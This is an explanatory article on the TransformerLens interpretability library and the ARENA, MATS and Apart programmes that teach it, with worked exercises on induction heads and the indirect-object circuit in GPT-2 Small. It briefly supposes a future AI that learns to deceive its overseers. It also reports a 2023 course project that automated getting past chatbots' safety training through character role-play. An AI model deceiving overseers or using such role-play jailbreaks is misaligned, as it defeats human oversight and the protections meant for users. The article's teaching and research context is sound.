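# How TransformerLens exercises became a first project in interpretability: ARENA, MATS, Apart's hackathons and the list of 200 open problems

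## What are TransformerLens and the four efforts that taught people to use it?

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library for examining what happens inside a language model as it processes text. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. He meant it for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. From late 2022, four efforts taught newcomers to use the library or gave them projects to use it on: ARENA, a course built on programming exercises; MATS, a mentorship programme; Apart Research's weekend hackathons; and a list of 200 open problems that Nanda published. Together they offered newcomers a way to progress from notebook exercises to a first research project.

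### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-style language models are transformers that take a piece of text and assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The TransformerLens demonstration uses GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The model first looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second list that depends on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. If *x* is the stream at one position, a layer changes it in two steps (leaving aside a rescaling of *x* before each):

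*x* → *x* + the summed outputs of the layer's 12 attention heads

*x* → *x* + MLP(*x*)

Because every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can split its final value into the contributions of individual heads and layers, and much of the field's method depends on this.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda explained the mechanism through three lists that a head computes for each token. The query describes what information the position needs, the key describes what information the position has, and the value is the information itself. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted average of the values into the stream. The full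 table of weights is the head's attention pattern.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results over all tokens. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so the logits of other tokens don't affect it.

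### What mechanistic interpretability looks for

Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every number in it, but training, not a person, produced the program that those numbers carry out. In February 2023, Nanda told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the researcher's task was like recovering source code from a compiled program.

One example of success is Nanda's own study of a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. He told The Inside View that the model represents each number as a rotation round a circle and uses trigonometric identities to combine two rotations into one. A person can write down and check that algorithm, but it is a toy example. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable task. The best-known example involves induction heads, which continue a sequence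 that has already appeared in the text. In early 2023 Nanda counted only three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he wanted at least 20.

Nanda gave Filan two reasons for doing this work. It was fun, and a future system might behave well either because it is aligned or because it has learned to deceive, so people need to be able to look inside it. He agreed with critics that the successes so far came from tidy, algorithmic tasks, often in small models, and that the methods might fail on harder problems. MLP layers were also still largely a mystery. In the Inside View interview, Nanda estimated that 30 to 50 people worked in the field, up from about five when he joined. Those figures are offhand, but they give a rough sense of how much a few dozen newcomers could change.

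An activation is a number or list of numbers that a model computes internally while processing an input. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one text to the next. Researchers can test whether activations carry some piece of information, such as the fact that a sentence is in French, by training a simple classifier on them, called a linear probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split activations into many features, with only a few active at once. Researchers adopted it because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

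To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene in the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test whether that activation causes a behaviour. Both depend on hooks, which are functions that run at a chosen point inside the model and can read or change the activation there.

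### What the library does for its user

One line of code loads a model by name. Another runs it on a text and stores every activation along the way:

```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The cat sat on the")
pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

The second line fetches the first layer's attention patterns, one grid per head, with a weight for each pair of tokens. Storing every activation uses a lot of memory when the model is large or the text is long, so the user can choose to store only some activations and stop the run early.

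TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the library's reference notebook, has two worked examples of changing activations in the middle of a run. The simpler one is an ablation, in which a hook of a few lines sets the value vectors of one head in the first layer to zero while the model reads a 33-token sentence. (The explanation refers to head 7, but the code uses head 8.) The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 5.453. Since the loss is an average of negative log probabilities, the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 1.8% to about 0.4%. An older copy of the *Main Demo Notebook* uses the same head and sentence and has the same starting loss, but its ablated loss is only 4.117. Whatever the cause of this difference, it is a reason for learners not to read much into the size of the effect.

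The other example is activation patching on two sentences that differ in a single name. In the "clean" one Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the right continuation is John. In the "corrupted" one John does the giving, and the right continuation is Mary. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The logit difference, John minus Mary, is 4.276 on the clean sentence and −2.738 on the corrupted one. The code then runs the model on the corrupted sentence about 200 times, each time copying in the residual stream from the clean run at one layer and one position, and scores each patch:

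score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 that it restored the clean answer completely. The resulting grid of scores is a map of where in the model the deciding information sits at each stage.

### The same experiment before TransformerLens

Anthropic's researchers could already do all this. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the in-house tool they built for interpretability research, which Nanda credits as the main inspiration for his own library. People outside Anthropic had good software for training models and for running them, above all from the company Hugging Face, but little for examining their internals.

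They did have PyTorch, the standard programming framework for neural networks, which has its own hooks. Nanda called these "incredibly janky". They attach to a layer and expose only its input and output, so the user has to know how the programmer of each model divided it into layers. Hugging Face's version of GPT-2, for example, computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads in one step and returns them as a single list of 2,304 numbers per token. To ablate head 8 as above, a researcher had to work out that its values occupy places 2,048 to 2,111 of that list, counting from zero, and then repeat the work for any model with a different layout. Changing an attention pattern generally meant rewriting the attention code.

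PyTorch's hooks also stay in place until the user removes them, and a forgotten one corrupts the next experiment without warning. TransformerLens's helper function clears the hooks when a run ends, but an error partway through can leave them behind.

Knowledge of the field was as hard to access as a model's activations. Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to gather terms that had been scattered across papers, few of which were written as introductions.

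### From EasyTransformer to version 3

In his note to TransformerLens users, Nanda wrote that he built the library because he was frustrated with the open tools he found when he tried independent research. He also wanted people without a job at a well-equipped lab to be able to enter the field. He designed the library to suit the way he liked to work, with as little delay as possible between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result.

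The code repository dates from 26 August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *neelnanda-io/transformerlens*. Nanda first called the library EasyTransformer. It had become TransformerLens by 25 December 2022, the date piwheels' *transformer-lens* gives for version 0.2.0, the earliest release it lists under that name. Version 1.0.0 followed on 16 January 2023.

For its first three years, the library converted every supported model into one common internal structure. An experiment written for one model would then run on another with few changes, which was very convenient for teaching. However, the maintainers had to reimplement each new kind of model by hand. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as primary maintainer in April 2024. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that missing models were already among users' most common complaints.

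Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, succeeded him in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 17 April. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explained that the new version keeps Hugging Face's own code for each model and wraps it in an adapter that adds hooks at standard points. Support grew from roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0 to 48 architectures and some 9,000 models. DepScope's *transformer-lens* listed version 3.1.0 as the current release at the end of April 2026, with about 19,000 downloads a week. By September, the library supported 15,000 models in more than 140 families, according to the project description mirrored in GitCode's *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. Older notebooks still run through a compatibility layer, but Larson intends to remove the original way of loading models in the next major version.

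In the years when most of the teaching material was developed, TransformerLens made GPT-2 and similar models very easy to study, but its support for newer models lagged.

### The four efforts

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London course that teaches the programming skills needed for AI safety research. Callum McDougall started it in late 2022 and wrote its interpretability tutorials, which use TransformerLens and include exercises and solutions. The library's front page recommends these tutorials to beginners.

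MATS, originally ML Alignment Theory Scholars, places junior researchers with an experienced mentor for a period of research. It began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which is why it was known early on as SERI MATS. Nanda became one of its mentors.

Apart Research, which Esben Kran founded in 2022, runs weekend hackathons in which small teams take an AI safety question from idea to short report. Kran, Nanda and others also wrote a paper on interpreting neurons that the TransformerLens front page lists as research done with the library.

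In late December 2022, Nanda began publishing the list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He described it to Filan as a map of the field, with his views on why each area matters and advice on approaching the problems.

Two claims about these materials need testing. The first is that they brought in people without a lab job or an academic supervisor who would otherwise have done something else. A list of successful graduates cannot settle this, since people who finish a demanding course may have found another way in without it. The second is that the shared exercises narrowed what newcomers studied, towards small GPT-style models, attention heads and the few techniques that the notebooks teach. This is hard to test because beginners using free online notebooks were limited to small models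 anyway, and Nanda had argued from the outset that a small model was enough for many of the important problems.

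## What does a learner do in the exercises?

ARENA's interpretability exercises take a learner from writing a small GPT to reproducing the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, though not everyone gets that far. In its outline for the second version of the course, ARENA gave the chapter eight days. Participants had to spend the first four building and training transformers and using TransformerLens to find induction heads. For the other four, they chose among the remaining sets, including the one on indirect object identification. BlueDot, another AI safety training organisation, also lists that set as optional in its *Unit 2* syllabus. The choice has since widened, and Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counted 12 interpretability sets in August 2026, including some on linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

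### Writing a GPT, then opening one

The learner first writes the parts of a transformer in PyTorch, joins them into a working model and samples text from it. Attention takes the most care. For one head, let *q*ᵢ be the query at position *i*, and *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ the key and value at position *j*. In GPT-2 Small each of these is a list of 64 numbers. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

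A(i, j) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / 8) / (sum of exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / 8) over all m ≤ i)

for *j* up to *i*, and zero for later positions. (The 8 is the square root of 64, and keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists.) The head then averages the values *v*ⱼ with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get 768 numbers for the residual stream. A learner who forgets to exclude the later positions gets a model with a suspiciously low training loss, because every position has access to the token it should be predicting.

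Kaieda, who worked through the material alone, mostly got stuck on array shapes rather than the mathematics. A 33-token sentence enters a layer of GPT-2 Small as a 33 × 768 array. The values form a 33 × 12 × 64 array, with 64 numbers for each of the 12 heads, and the attention patterns form a 12 × 33 × 33 array. Code that mixes up two of these dimensions may run without an error but produce meaningless results.

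Next, the learner loads GPT-2 Small through TransformerLens, stores its activations and plots the attention patterns. Each pattern is a square grid, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. Some heads show a bright stripe one step below the diagonal, which means each token attends to the one before it. Others put nearly all their attention on the first token, which researchers usually interpret as a sign that the head is inactive on that sentence.

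Learners can easily read too much into the plots. In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a TransformerLens notebook that shows how he investigates a model, Nanda warns against assuming that a head carries information about the token it attends to. By the later layers, the residual stream at a full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence, and a head that attends there may be moving that summary.

### The induction test

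TransformerLens's main notebook introduces induction heads with the example of a news article about Michael Jordan. Many surnames can follow "Michael", but if "Michael Jordan" has already appeared, an induction head attends to the earlier "Jordan" and raises that token's logit.

This takes two heads in different layers. At each position, a previous-token head in the earlier layer writes the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream. The stream at "Jordan" then contains the information that the preceding token was "Michael". In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Michael" matches that information, so the head attends to "Jordan" and copies it.

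The ARENA exercise uses a smaller model than GPT-2. According to *induction_experiment.py*, a script someone built from the exercise code, the model has two layers of 12 attention heads, no MLP layers and a vocabulary of 50,278 tokens. This mechanism needs at least two layers. The numbers below are for GPT-2 Small, on which the test works the same way.

The learner picks *n* tokens at random and feeds them to the model twice in a row. On the first copy there is nothing to predict from. If every one of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary is equally likely to come next, and the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), its expected loss is

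−(1/V) × (sum of ln *p*(*t*) over all *t*) ≥ ln V

The inequality holds because the average of some logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average, and the average of *V* probabilities that add up to one is 1/*V*. The two sides are equal only if the model gives every token the same probability. For GPT-2 Small, the minimum average loss over many sequences is ln(50,257), or about 10.8 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms), though a short sequence can fall below that by chance. In practice the loss is usually higher, because a model that has learned English gives tokens very uneven probabilities.

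The floor depends on how the learner draws the tokens. TransformerLens's main notebook draws them from only 9,000 entries in the vocabulary, which lowers the floor to ln(9,000), or 9.1, for a model that somehow picked up the restriction. A loss of 10 on the first copy would therefore be unremarkable in that notebook, but odd in a version of the exercise that draws from the full vocabulary.

The loss falls steeply on the second copy, to an average of about 0.7 nats when *n* is 32, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one half for the correct token. The first token of the second copy is still unpredictable, since nothing signals that a repeat is starting. Because the tokens are random, grammar and memorised phrases can't explain the fall.

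To find the heads responsible, the learner needs to know where an induction head should attend. With *n* = 5 and positions counted from zero, the input is:

```
position:  0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
token:     A  B  C  D  E  A  B  C  D  E
```

Take the second B, at position 6. The earlier B is five places back, at position 1, and the token that followed it is C, at position 2. That is four places back, or *n* − 1. The same holds for the second C, at position 7, where the head should attend to the D at position 3. A head's induction score is therefore its mean attention from each position *i* in the second copy to position *i* − (*n* − 1):

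score = (1/n) × (sum of A(i, i − (n − 1)) for i from n to 2n − 1)

The score lies between 0 and 1. ARENA's version adds a special start token at the beginning, which shifts every position by one but leaves the distance unchanged.

Using an offset of *n* instead of *n* − 1 is an easy mistake to make and a hard one to notice. It measures attention from the second B to the first B, which picks out duplicate-token heads. The model has these heads too, so the plot still shows bright squares. In his exploratory notebook, Nanda computes both scores, along with a third for previous-token heads.

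Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero. In GPT-2 Small, L5H5 has the highest induction score, at about 0.93. Four more heads score above 0.8, and the next highest scores about 0.55.

A high score shows where a head attends, but not how it affects the model's prediction. Nanda mentions heads that have the right pattern but lower the logit of the token that came next, for reasons he couldn't explain. So the learner ablates the high-scoring heads with a hook that sets their output to zero. Removing L5H5 and the four other high-scoring heads raises the loss on the second copy from 0.7 nats to 5.3, and lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 50% to 0.5%. Removing five other heads from layers 8 to 11 instead raises the loss only to 0.9.

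That comparison depends on choosing sensible heads for the control. Removing heads from the first three layers raises the loss to about 4.7, although they aren't induction heads. The induction heads need information from earlier heads, so a learner can infer little about which later heads matter by damaging the early layers.

*Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner's notes on a similar exercise from another free curriculum, reports that the exercise took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

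### Finding the heads that choose a name

In the set on indirect object identification, learners tackle the harder question of which parts of GPT-2 Small together produce a particular answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They chose the task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

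The measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that over 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because such a sentence can also continue with "the" or "them". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name is the most likely token.

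McDougall based ARENA's exercises on Nanda's exploratory notebook, which uses eight sentences in four pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ only in who gives, so each name is the right answer once. This cancels a bias in the model, whose final layer raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" regardless of the sentence. The average logit difference is 3.55, so the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

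The learner works backwards from the output. Since the final residual stream is a sum, the learner can split the 3.55 into contributions from individual layers and heads, which Nanda calls direct logit attribution. Almost all of the positive contribution comes from the attention heads in layer 9, especially L9H6 and L9H9. Later attention layers make the answer worse, mainly through L10H7 and L11H10.

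Direct logit attribution only reveals the heads that write the answer. To find the ones that they depend on, the learner turns to activation patching. Keep the sentence above as the clean one, and let the corrupted one be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The logit difference stays Mary minus John for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 3 on the clean sentence and −3 on the corrupted one, and that copying one clean activation into the corrupted run brings it to 1.5. The patching score, by the formula given earlier, is

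(1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

so the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. It doesn't follow that the activation does three quarters of the work. The same information passes through one layer after another, so patching the stream at any of several layers can restore nearly all of the difference, and the scores don't have to add up to one.

Patching also misses whatever the two sentences have in common. Both should end with a name, and both mention Mary and John, so the components that establish those facts produce the same output in both runs, and patching them changes nothing.

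In the notebook, nearly all the relevant information is at the second mention of the giver until about layer 7. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move it to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Patching heads one at a time shows that the important ones fall into early, middle and late groups. The learner can also patch a head's attention pattern (where it attends) separately from its values (what it copies). The pattern matters for the early and late groups, and the values matter for the middle group.

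This fits Wang and colleagues' account. Early heads detect that John has occurred before. Middle heads, which they named S-inhibition heads after the subject of the sentence, carry that information to the final position and steer the late heads away from John. The late heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The published circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10, which push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

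Two of the early heads are L5H5 and L6H9, which the learner has already met as induction heads. In the example, they attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Predicting "went" again wouldn't help here, but later heads use the match and its position to determine which name to avoid. A learner who had labeled L5H5 as a head that "copies the next token" would have missed this role.

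Wang and colleagues studied the links between heads with path patching, which changes a head's output only as it reaches one chosen component and holds the other attention heads on the way fixed. ARENA's learners also write code for path patching. While preparing the exercises, McDougall found many variants, some of them complicated, so he starts with the simplest, which patches the path from a single head straight to the final residual stream. The exercises build up to reproducing one of the paper's charts, which shows how much each head in the circuit adds.

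### When removing a head changes very little

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers they knew about to check whether they had found every one. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads in the later layers had taken over the same function. The researchers called these heads backup name movers, because most of them did little of this work while the main ones were in place.

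An invented example shows why this makes ablation misleading. Suppose that heads P and Q can each produce the right answer, but Q stays inactive as long as P is working. The logit difference is 3 with both heads present, 3 without P, 3 without Q and 0 without either. Someone who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though P produces the entire logit difference when both are present and Q replaces it when P is removed.

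*Copy Suppression* (2023), which McDougall co-wrote, describes two ways other heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already written into the residual stream. Without the name movers, they attend to the name more and raise its logit. Negative heads attend more to a name that earlier heads are predicting and lower its logit. Part of the repair happens because these heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

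The effect also appears outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. For many heads in the later layers, the components after the removed head made up for part of its loss, though rarely all of it. A small effect from ablating a head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing.

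In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) offered a remedy that a learner could code with the same hooks. They measure how much damage removing a head does in the intact model, measure it again once the main heads are gone, and rank heads by the increase. In the invented example, Q's effect rises from 0 to 3, which identifies it as a backup. On GPT-2 Small, the ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the method was no better than chance at finding the backups, so the increase seems to depend on which heads are missing.

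When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by 11% (0.28 out of 2.57), about twice the drop Wang and colleagues found. Some of the gap may come from the choice of ablation. Gong and colleagues set a head's output to zero, while Wang and colleagues replaced it with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. They used an average because zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never receive in normal use.

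### How McDougall turns a paper into exercises

McDougall has said that he starts from something concrete, ideally a notebook that already runs, then replicates it and breaks it up into exercises. The set on superposition (the way models represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions) began as a notebook from Anthropic.

He then replicates the main results himself, writing explanations to himself in the notebook. For each of the three sets he used as examples, most of this took one very intense weekend. He does this first so that he and the student end up in similar positions. He writes exercises to test the ideas he needed for the code, and hints for the places where he got stuck. Sometimes he turns a background calculation into an exercise. Anthropic's notebook computed a quantity called dimensionality, roughly the share of a dimension that each feature gets, inside a plotting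 function, and he made it a separate exercise because he thought students ought to understand it. He also likes each part to finish with a plot or some text from a model, not just a passed test.

McDougall chooses topics that people are still actively researching, that teach students both theory and a coding skill, and that don't need much computing power. Function vectors met all three criteria. A function vector is a list of numbers that researchers extract from a model while it does a task from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the vector during another run can make the model do the task without the examples. McDougall used the function vector exercises to introduce nnsight, another library for reading and changing activations, much as the induction exercises introduce TransformerLens. He was learning nnsight himself while he wrote them. He had planned separate exercises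 for extracting and inserting the vector, then realised that nnsight could do both in a single run, and drew a diagram to clarify this for himself. He included the diagram and a combined exercise in the course.

McDougall left out causal tracing because few people were still working on it, although its ideas had been influential. He added that students would find it unsatisfying, since it required carefully executing an exact algorithm and involved few distinct ideas, and that the obvious model to use was a bracket classifier on which Redwood Research had published a very long analysis. He may have confused the name with causal scrubbing, Redwood's method of testing an explanation by replacing every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant. His reasons fit that method much better, and the circuit exercises teach causal tracing at length under its later name, activation patching.

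The first criterion matters most for what newcomers went on to study. A course that follows active research reinforces whatever topics are popular when its author writes it, though it also changes with the field, as the later exercise sets on sparse autoencoders suggest.

### Working towards a known answer

Before his first experiment on the name task, Nanda invites readers to think about how a transformer might solve it, then reasons it through himself, admitting that he is "cheating somewhat, since I know the answer". The student has a similar advantage. Someone has already established that GPT-2 Small can do the task, picked sentences in which every name is a single token, chosen a suitable measure and found that a few heads account for most of the model's performance, so if a plot comes out blank, the student can safely assume a bug.

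The exercises are a good way to learn technique. Afterwards, a student can write a hook, knows what a patching score means, and has seen an induction head turn up in an unexpected role. Students also get quick feedback, because they can find a wrong offset or a mislabelled axis by comparing their work with the solution. But the exercises give no practice in choosing a question, or in deciding whether a blank plot means a bug, a poor measure or a behaviour with no tidy circuit behind it.

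Students' code is harder to check once they go beyond the set problems, because ARENA's tests cover only the functions that the exercises require. The script built from ARENA's induction exercise is meant to strip the two-layer model down automatically to the heads that induction needs. Its scoring function looks up the logit of the token already at each position, when it should look up the logit of the next token. It also averages over both copies, although its description mentions only the second.

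A small next step is to repeat a solved exercise on a model that has no published answer. In *Observing and Validating Induction heads in SOLU-8l-old*, poppingtonic ran the repeated-token test on a different small model and compared the scores with GPT-2 Small's. The code hardly changes, but the student now has to decide what counts as a high score. Kaieda also went beyond the exercises and ran experiments on why GPT-2 keeps working after it loses an attention head.

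The known answer is also less complete than it looks to a learner doing the exercise. With the rest of the model replaced by averages, the published circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the gap was as large as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. They could not explain most of those sets, and they left the MLP layers largely unexamined.

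Published labels can be wrong as well. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a head in another small model that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended to the previous token more than to any other token only 42% of the time. A student whose result disagreed with the label might well have changed the result to match.

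Haklay and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the name circuit, with their roles, before running any experiments. They had built an AI agent to analyse circuits, and realised that it might have matched the published answer partly by recalling it. The same doubt now applies to students' answers. Kaieda worked through ARENA with Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, and recommends it for asking why a solution works and for trying out side questions. But the assistant may also give the answer to this exercise without being asked, so reproducing the circuit correctly is no longer much evidence that a student could have found it.

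### Puzzles without a published solution

McDougall's monthly challenges come closer to research. According to *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, the page that collects them, he made them to accompany the first chapter of ARENA's material. Each month he released a tiny trained model, and participants had to work out what algorithm it had learned. He posted solutions with the next problem and credited the best entry. Later he began giving hints in the group's Slack channel and played down the competition so that more people could take part.

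The October problem in *Mech Interp Challenge* was a model that sorts lists. It has one layer with two attention heads and no MLP. Given 11, 2, 5, 0, 3, 9 and a separator, it should output 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 11, one number at a time. A natural guess is that after outputting 3, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than 3, and copies it. If so, the head should attend from 3 more strongly to 5 than to 9, and more strongly to 9 than to 11, and should ignore 0 and 2. Because the model has a single layer, neither head can use the other's output, which leaves few other places where the algorithm could be. But the solver still has to check the guess, because training only required correct output and could have produced another method, or one that fails on certain lists.

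These challenges inspired a similar series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*, from David Bau's research group at Northeastern University. The puzzles come with trained weights and a starter notebook. One model counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Another finds the largest number in a list and has two versions. The easier version is a one-layer transformer that handles single digits. The harder one has two layers and receives two-digit numbers one digit at a time, so it has to compare the tens digits before the units. The group paused the series for the summer of 2026, with a new puzzle due in September.

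A learner starting one of these puzzles doesn't know the algorithm, but does know exactly what task the model learned and that the model is small enough for one person to reverse-engineer in a month. Someone studying a behaviour in a full-sized language model can't be sure of either.

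## How did ARENA grow, and how much do its participants learn?

ARENA grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research held twice in Berkeley in 2022. Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure planned the first as a three-week bootcamp in January for about 20 people, and 28 took part. Redwood advertised about 40 places for the second, in August.

MLAB's participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. They wrote an image classifier and a simple copy of part of PyTorch in the first week, and GPT-2 in the second. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, preferred small programming tasks to reading papers or replicating whole ones, because learners find out much sooner whether they have understood something. All three taught weeks included some interpretability. Shlegeris thought looking inside models was a good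 way to learn how they work, whatever research a person went on to do.

Redwood Research didn't publish its bootcamp exercises. Readers of the announcement soon asked for them, including one who hoped to run an unofficial version in Finland. Redwood later offered the curriculum on request, but had no plans for a third bootcamp. ARENA put its own exercises online for anyone to use.

### Interpretability's share of the timetable

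ARENA's second run lasted from 22 May to 30 June 2023. In their report on it, O'Rourke and McDougall named MLAB and Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum as the course's main sources. ARENA had advertised nine days on transformers and interpretability but taught eight, a third of all taught days. Another five days covered the basics of neural networks, seven covered reinforcement learning and four covered training large models across many processors. Projects filled the remaining time.

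O'Rourke and McDougall thought this was too much. They saw good reasons to teach interpretability, because students get quick feedback, need little background or computing power, and have many open problems to choose from. But they believed newcomers liked the field partly because courses such as ARENA had produced so much teaching material for it. They eventually wanted to cover other areas of AI safety in the same depth, but they hoped to work with experts in those areas first, and they worried that good public teaching material might also help people make AI more capable.

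The third run, in early 2024, had 11 participants and lasted four weeks. In September 2024 ARENA took 33 people and adopted the five-week timetable it still uses. The first week, on neural networks, is optional. The next three weeks cover, in turn, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations (tests of what a language model can do and how it tends to behave). The last week is for projects. ARENA added the evaluations week because the subject had become important and ARENA knew of no good material for teaching it.

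Interpretability's share of the taught time therefore fell from a third to a quarter, or from 42% to a third excluding the introductory material.

ARENA's classes have not grown since 2024, but more people now apply for places. The fourth run drew about 350 applications, the sixth about 280, and the eighth, from 25 May to 26 June 2026, drew 571. ARENA's report on the eighth run gives two figures for how many people it accepted. The summary mentions 30 offers, while a later passage mentions 35 people selected, eight of whom could not attend. The second figure fits better, because 27 people started the course. Of those, 26 finished.

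If ARENA accepted 35, about 6% of applicants got a place, compared with more than 9% in the fourth run. Applicants take a coding test and an interview, and ARENA says it is not an entry-level programme. The course has also become much better funded. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave it £245,895 in July 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2024) and £817,200 the following year (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025).

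### Five weeks in a shared office

Participants in the second run worked in a rented office near Moorgate, alongside MATS researchers. ARENA now takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared by safety organisations, academics and other training programmes. In 2024 between 80 and 100 people worked there.

A taught day usually starts with a lecture, and then participants work through the exercises in pairs. A pair that gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack. At the end of the day, participants fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers about their partner to choose future pairs.

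Participants in the eighth run disagreed about pair programming more than about any other part of the course. Many called it the most valuable way to work through the material. About ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, and about as many praised them. They rated the value of being at LISA at 9.4 out of 10 on average, and often said they learned most about the field over shared meals. However, four said the office had become so crowded that they found it hard to concentrate.

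In the final week, participants choose a question for a capstone project. O'Rourke and McDougall described four projects from 2023 that had impressed them. Three looked inside models. One group studied how a maze-solving network came to pursue the wrong goal, another traced how information moves through a language model as it reads a long prompt, and a third looked for directions in GPT-2 XL's activations that correspond to truth. The fourth group automated a way to get past chatbots' safety training by having them play a character. The method worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B. Several participants kept working on their projects long after the course. These projects show what a strong group could do rather than what was typical, because O'Rourke and McDougall picked the best examples.

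### The notebooks outside London

By the time of the 2023 report, more than 2,800 people had visited the site hosting the exercises, and over 300 had joined ARENA's Slack group. Nanda's trainees at MATS used the material heavily, and six of the 15 rated it among their three most helpful resources. Visitor numbers are weak evidence of learning, since someone who opened one page counts the same as someone who finished every exercise.

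Other groups built courses around the notebooks. One learner's page of notes, *ARENA*, describes a study group that worked through them. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* advertised a two-week course in summer 2025 that included ARENA material. After its sixth run, in autumn 2025, ARENA concluded that it could achieve more by supporting people who studied elsewhere than by making small improvements to the London course. It has since moved the exercises to a new website and plans to add user accounts and progress trackers.

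The best-documented of these courses is TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, which teaches ARENA's material to people who can't leave their jobs or studies. It first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met in person every Saturday from 9:30 to 5 for 14 weeks, and a teaching assistant joined remotely. They studied for another three hours and 25 minutes a week on average.

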